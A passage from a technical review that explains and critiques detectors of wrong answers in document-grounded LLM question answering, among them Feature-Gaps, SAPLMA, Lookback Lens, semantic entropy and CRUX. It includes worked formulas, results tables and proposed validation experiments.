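| Context comprehension | (1, −1, 2) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 |
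| Honesty | (3, 0, 1) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 2.4 + 0.6 = 3.0 |

Suppose that fitting to the labels has produced the rule

$$\text{risk} = -0.5\times\text{reliance} - 1.0\times\text{comprehension} - 0.4\times\text{honesty}.$$

The answer's risk is −1.0 − 1.0 − 1.2 = −3.2. A second answer with readings of 2.4, −0.5 and 2.5 has a risk of −1.7. The detector uses only the order of the risks, so it would flag the second answer first, mainly because of its low comprehension reading.

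A third answer has a reliance reading of 0, a comprehension reading of 1.2 and an honesty reading of 5. Its risk is also −3.2, because the high honesty reading makes up for the missing reliance. In a distance between hidden states, gaps along perpendicular directions can't cancel this way. The score is a weighted sum of the three readings, which the researchers fitted to correctness. The derivation explains why they chose those readings but doesn't guarantee the result.

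### Measuring how well a score ranks errors

Besides AUROC, Bakman and colleagues use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how quickly accuracy rises as a system discards its riskiest answers. If $A$ is the average accuracy of the remaining answers over all possible numbers of discarded answers,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}}-A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}}-A_{\text{random}}}.$$

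Discarding answers at random gives 0, and discarding every wrong answer before any right one gives 1. A negative value means the score does worse than random choice.

In the AUROC example, the two wrong answers scored 0.9 and 0.4 and the two right ones 0.5 and 0.1. Accuracy is 1/2 with all four answers kept, then 2/3, 1/2 and 1 as the riskiest remaining answer is discarded each time. These accuracies average about 0.67. A perfect ranking would average about 0.79 and a random one 0.5, so the PRR is about 0.57. The AUROC for the same answers was 0.75. The paper multiplies both measures by 100.

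### Results against other detectors

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with 1,000 questions each from Qasper, HotpotQA and NarrativeQA. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the answers, with instructions to accept those that were accurate according to the document. Three of the 11 rival methods are especially useful for comparison.

SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in 2023, trains a classifier on the model's hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. Like Feature-Gaps, it uses hidden states, but it doesn't specify in advance what to look for in them.

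Lookback Lens, by Chuang and colleagues (2024), uses attention instead. According to the description in *LEMON* (2026), it compares the average attention that a head gives to each token of the prompt, $\bar A_p$, with the average it gives to each token of the response so far, $\bar A_r$. The usual ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\bar A_p}{\bar A_p + \bar A_r}.$$

A low ratio $\rho$ suggests that the model is following its own words rather than the document. The averages are per token, so the ratio can be low even if most of the attention goes to the prompt. With 400 prompt tokens at 0.002 each and 33 response tokens at 0.006 each, the prompt gets about 80% of the attention, but $\rho$ is only 0.25. A classifier then learns from the ratios of all the heads.

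Semantic entropy needs no labelled answers. The model answers the same question several times, and another model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. The entropy across the groups is the risk score. If three of five answers mean Spain and two mean Argentina, the score is about 0.67 nats, and if all five agree it is zero.

The table gives the PRR. The last column shows the highest score among all the competing methods. These include SAR, which gives more weight to the relevant words and samples, and Eccentricity, which measures how far apart the sampled answers are.

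| Model and questions | Feature-Gaps | SAPLMA | Lookback Lens | Semantic entropy | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 64.9 | 59.9 | – | 42.7 | 59.9 (SAPLMA) |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 66.6 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 53.5 (SAR) |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | 59.7 | 47.3 | – | 51.9 | 59.7 (SAR) |
| Mistral, Qasper | 59.7 | 44.4 | – | 51.6 | 54.9 (SAR) |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 54.2 | 53.2 | 52.2 | 42.1 | 53.2 (SAPLMA) |
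| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 38.5 | 53.8 | – | 54.4 | 55.5 (Eccentricity) |
| Qwen, Qasper | 58.5 | 59.1 | – | 41.4 | 59.1 (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 62.6 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 35.8 | 60.0 (Lookback Lens) |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 51.0 | 45.1 | – | 47.5 | 48.5 (SAR) |

Lookback Lens has scores only for HotpotQA because storing all the attention weights for the longer documents took more memory than eight 40-gigabyte processors had.

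Feature-Gaps has the highest PRR in six of the nine rows and ties for the highest in a seventh. The 13-point gain in the paper's abstract matches the result for Llama on HotpotQA, by far its best. Its lead over the best rival in each row averages 1.3 points, or 3.6 without Mistral on NarrativeQA. This is a demanding comparison, since nobody would know in advance which rival would do best. Against SAPLMA alone, the average lead is 4.7 points of PRR but only 1.2 points of AUROC.

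Bakman and colleagues claim that Feature-Gaps ranks first or second on both measures everywhere except for Mistral on NarrativeQA. The table has one more exception, Mistral on HotpotQA, where Feature-Gaps has an AUROC of 71.4. That is behind SAPLMA (73.3) and a sampling method called Kernel Language Entropy (71.9), and level with Lookback Lens.

They attribute Mistral's poor result on NarrativeQA to length, because 13.3% of the samples exceeded the model's 32,000-token limit. However, SAPLMA scored 53.8 using the same model's hidden states on the same long texts. Length may have damaged these three readings in particular, but it did not make Mistral's hidden states useless for predicting errors.

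Feature-Gaps takes little compute to run. It needs three dot products per answer and no extra samples, whereas the researchers generated five more answers per question for semantic entropy. But it needs labelled answers, and the claim that 64 are enough to beat the other methods is too strong. With 64 labels, Feature-Gaps beat the best competing method in only three of the nine cases. On Qasper, its PRR fell from about 59 to 38.3 for Mistral and 41.1 for Qwen, below several methods that need no labels.

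### New kinds of question

A detector trained on labelled answers may learn something specific to one set of questions. Bakman and colleagues therefore trained Feature-Gaps and SAPLMA on one dataset and tested them on another, for every pair of datasets. They report that Feature-Gaps generalised better.

Other studies confirm that SAPLMA does worse on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on. *TriLens* (2026) found that SAPLMA's average AUROC fell from 0.778 on the kind of question it was trained on to 0.678 on other kinds. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) used Gemma 3 12B to train detectors on two question sets and test them on a third, and both its own method and an ordinary linear probe did poorly. Detectors transfer even less well between models. When *CHORD* (2026) trained SAPLMA on one 8-billion-parameter model and applied it to another, its performance fell almost to chance. Feature-Gaps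 would also need new directions for each model, because it computes them from that model's hidden states.

Good transfer is useful in practice, but it doesn't confirm that the readings measure what their names suggest. The detector in *TriLens*, which uses the entropy of the logit-lens readout at each layer and is not based on assumptions about reliance, comprehension or honesty, also transferred well, with its AUROC falling only from 0.907 to 0.848. A detector with three inputs has fewer ways to fit the peculiarities of a dataset than one with thousands, and this alone could explain much of the advantage over SAPLMA.

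### What the three readings measure

If the three readings tracked separate causes of error, each should detect errors that the others miss, and combining them should improve prediction considerably. Bakman and colleagues tested each reading alone, and the table gives the PRR.

| Model and questions | Reliance | Comprehension | Honesty | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Qasper | 43.6 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 64.9 |
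| Llama, HotpotQA | 38.8 | 66.8 | 57.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama, NarrativeQA | −16.9 | 52.2 | 56.7 | 59.7 |
| Mistral, Qasper | 60.7 | 27.4 | 51.4 | 59.6 |
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 52.4 | 52.3 | 54.9 | 54.2 |
| Mistral, NarrativeQA | 21.8 | 21.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, Qasper | 42.5 | 33.5 | 52.9 | 58.5 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 56.9 | 61.8 | 35.1 | 62.6 |
| Qwen, NarrativeQA | 48.0 | 56.9 | 44.2 | 51.0 |

The combination beats the best single reading for each case in five cases and loses to it in four, with an average gain of 0.6 points. Its advantage is that it performs more consistently than any one reading. Choosing one reading in advance would give worse results on average, since even honesty, the best overall, has a mean PRR of 50.2, compared with 57.3 for the combination. Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that the combination adds little beyond this consistency. The simplest explanation is that all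 three readings contain much of the same information about whether the answer is right. Correlations between the readings would show how much they overlap.

The reading that best predicts wrong answers also changes from case to case. On NarrativeQA it is honesty for Llama and Mistral but comprehension for Qwen. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to chance in the small set of labelled examples, though it could also reflect different weaknesses in the models, which would be consistent with the theory. If they are right about chance, a low comprehension reading is weak evidence that poor comprehension caused a particular wrong answer.

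Context reliance has the weakest results. For Llama on NarrativeQA its PRR is −16.9, meaning that the answers with the safest scores were wrong more often than answers chosen at random. The researchers had selected the layer where context reliance worked best on the labelled answers, so the relationship apparently reversed on new questions from the same dataset. The combined score was still 59.7, presumably because the fitted weights gave context reliance little influence.

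Honesty was the best single predictor in five of the nine cases, but the honesty reading probably reflects uncertainty or a mismatch between the answer and the text rather than lying. The prompts asked only for a brief, complete answer from the document, and nothing rewarded a false one, so there is little reason to think the models were deliberately misreporting the plots of novels or the contents of research papers. The honesty reading of Zou and colleagues may also have detected uncertainty or a mismatch when it flagged hallucinations.

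The comprehension contrast has a different problem. It appends the right answer to a document to simulate a reader who has already worked it out, but this also gives the model a sentence to copy. The resulting direction may therefore detect the answer's words in the prompt rather than comprehension. It would still predict errors, because questions are easier when the document states the answer outright. It would be least useful for the landlord's question about the dog, where the right date appears nowhere in the records.

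*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) shows that a direction built from pairs of prepared examples can transfer badly to answers the model generates itself. Detection reached an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared examples, but the direction scored 0.477, slightly worse than chance, on the model's own answers. Feature-Gaps avoids part of this problem because it uses the model's own answers throughout and chooses its layers by how well they work on those answers. But it also uses documents with the right answer appended, which are not available in normal use.

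### Would other directions do as well?

Because the layers and weights come from labelled answers, even meaningless directions might predict errors. To check this, Bakman and colleagues replaced the three directions with random ones and several other alternatives. These are the averages of their nine PRR scores:

| Directions | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 |
| PCA on ordinary prompts | 17.1 |
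| PCA on one side of each contrast ("be honest") | 35.6 |
| PCA on the other side ("be a liar") | 40.4 |
| Average for right answers minus average for wrong ones | 49.1 |
| Feature-Gaps | 57.3 |

Random directions scored 34.5 for Llama on Qasper, so choosing layers and weights by correctness can produce a moderately good score even when the directions carry no information. Feature-Gaps scored much higher than random directions in every case, which shows that the contrasts contribute information. It usually also beat the direction from wrong answers to right ones, although that direction scored 10 points higher for Mistral on NarrativeQA.

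This comparison lacks contrasts unrelated to the theory. A researcher could use "answer cheerfully" and "answer gloomily", or "answer as a lawyer" and "answer as a child", with the same choice of layers and weights. If those directions scored close to 57, the success of Feature-Gaps would come from contrasting prompts in general. If they scored close to 17, the evidence for the three named abilities would be much stronger.

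### Predicting an error and explaining it

Feature-Gaps predicts errors fairly well, but its labels record only whether an answer was right, not whether a wrong answer came from memory, misreading or misreporting. Fitting its weights to these labels therefore can't train the detector to distinguish these causes. The hallucination neurons also predicted wrong answers without being shown to cause them, since silencing the neurons did not make the models more accurate.

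A detector doesn't need access to the model that made the error. *Grounding Probes* (2026) had a second model read answers written by other models, and trained linear probes on the reader's hidden states. The probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943, apparently in AUROC, on question answering from HaluEval, a set of hallucination examples they had not been trained on. The reader's hidden states can't contain the writer's intentions, so the probes must have used something in the text itself.

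Feature-Gaps takes its measurements from the tokens of a finished answer, so it may also be using signals from how the model processes the text when reading it. *Grounding Probes* did not test probes in the same way on the hidden states of the models that wrote the answers, so it leaves open how much more information those states contain.

To test the explanation, an experimenter could collect errors whose causes are known. Documents that contradict a fact the model remembers well would produce reliance errors. Invented leases would produce comprehension errors, because the model can't answer from memory. Prompts like those of Ren and colleagues, which reward a false statement about something the model has read, would produce honesty errors. If the readings are named accurately, each should be low for its own group of errors and normal for the other two. Steering would be a further test,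 because pushing the model along the reliance direction should correct the reliance errors and do little for the errors about invented leases. The published experiments only relate the readings to correctness, and they do not seem to have been independently replicated.

### Comparing answers with and without a document

A detector can also measure reliance from a model's behaviour. CRUX, which Yuan, Zhang and Kao (2025), in *A Context-Aware Dual-Metric Framework for Confidence Estimation in Large Language Models*, proposed in August 2025, samples ten answers with the document and ten without it. It groups each set by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and calculates how much the document reduces the entropy:

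$$\Delta H = H(\text{without the document}) - H(\text{with the document}).$$

Suppose a model answers a question four times without the document and four times with it. If the answers without the document all differ and three of the four with it agree, the entropies are 1.39 and 0.56 nats, so the document reduces the uncertainty by 0.82 nats (calculated from the unrounded entropies).

A small $\Delta H$ can mean either that the model already knew the answer or that it failed to understand the document. CRUX therefore adds a second measure, the similarity of all 20 answers to one another, and a small neural network combines the two into a confidence score. The table compares the AUROC of this score with that of $\Delta H$ alone and that of the best of six older methods, which measure how much the sampled answers agree.

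| Questions | Llama 3 8B, ΔH alone | Llama 3 8B, CRUX | Llama 3 8B, best rival | Qwen 14B, ΔH alone | Qwen 14B, CRUX | Qwen 14B, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.754 | 0.785 | 0.763 |
| SQuAD | 0.891 | 0.917 | 0.914 | 0.736 | 0.779 | 0.744 |
| QuAC | 0.895 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 0.717 | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.891 | 0.936 | 0.901 | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.677 |
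| EduQG (educational) | 0.763 | 0.957 | 0.943 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.879 |

CRUX is best in every row, though its lead for Llama on QuAC is only 0.0004. The document's influence doesn't fully explain this result, because $\Delta H$ alone does worse than the best rival in eight of the ten comparisons. The second measure adds most for Llama on EduQG, where models can answer many questions from general knowledge, as Yuan and colleagues point out. It therefore helps partly by giving credit to answers that don't depend on the document. These results can't be compared with those of Feature-Gaps, because the two studies used different questions, models and marking.

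CRUX can misjudge answers when the document conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose an older model answers "Argentina" ten times out of ten without the match report and "Spain" ten times out of ten with it. Both entropies are zero, so $\Delta H$ is zero, even though the report changed every answer. The 20 answers are also split evenly between the two countries, which looks like confusion. CRUX would probably give low confidence to "Spain", the right answer. If the model ignored the report and answered "Argentina" all 20 times, $\Delta H$ would again be zero, but the perfect agreement on a wrong answer would look like reliable knowledge.

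*LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) removed the documents from 400 cases. In 41 of them (10.2%), a model that had answered correctly with the document gave a consistent wrong answer without it.

A score for one fixed answer avoids this problem. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) compares the probability of the same words with and without the document:

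$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P_{\text{doc}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{none}}(y_t)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $P_{\text{doc}}$ and $P_{\text{none}}$ are the probabilities of each token, given the tokens before it, with and without the document. If the report raises the probability of "Spain" from 0.05 to 0.6, the gap is about 2.5. If it lowers "Argentina" from 0.85 to 0.3, the gap is about −1.0. The method also removes one passage at a time to find the one the answer depends on most. The method would still give a positive gap to any wrong answer that the document made more likely, such as the losing team in a match that was not in the model's training data.

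### Confident errors from misleading documents

Yuan and colleagues kept only questions that the document could answer correctly. False documents are harder for any detector that treats confidence as a sign of correctness. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, sampled 15 answers per question from three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models received no document, a correct one, or a misleading one that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to lead them to a plausible wrong answer. With misleading documents, almost none of the 15 answers were right for many questions.

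Zhou and colleagues examined questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a document but mostly got wrong with a misleading one. With the misleading document, the model's measured uncertainty became lower and less varied, most clearly in Gemma 3 12B. Its uncertainty should have risen if it had detected the conflict.

Their measure treats the $K$ highest logits, $a_1$ to $a_K$, as amounts of evidence:

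$$\text{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}.$$

With two logits of 19 and 9, the uncertainty is 2/30, or about 0.067. Adding 10 to both reduces it to 0.04 without changing any probability. Part of the drop that Zhou and colleagues measured could therefore reflect a general rise in the logits. They also averaged only the most confident tokens in each answer, which are likely to include names copied from the document. The almost complete lack of right answers across 15 samples is better evidence that the errors were consistent.

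Sampling methods such as semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026) found the same problem without deliberately false documents. On 58 questions that required four linked facts, one search system led the model to a wrong answer every time, and the model's repeated answers hardly varied.

Detectors that learn from labelled errors may do better. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 4 E4B with a mixture of original and rewritten documents. Across four sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.38 to 0.60, while two trained detectors, SAPLMA and Lookback Lens, had 0.91 to 0.96 and 0.94 to 0.97. Semantic entropy was below 0.5 on three of the four sets, so on those three the model's answers tended to vary less when they were wrong. The researchers had filtered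 the labels by consensus, which probably removed some difficult cases and made the trained detectors look better than they would in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, but they report AUROC scores for trivia, common misconceptions and mathematics, not for questions with misleading documents.

The labels used to train a detector also affect what it learns. If a model repeats the leaflet's misprinted dose of 300 mg, the answer counts as correct under the marking instructions Bakman and colleagues used. Feature-Gaps fitted to those labels should give the answer a low risk, which suits the proofreader but not the patient. To protect the patient, someone would have to label such answers as wrong and refit the detector.
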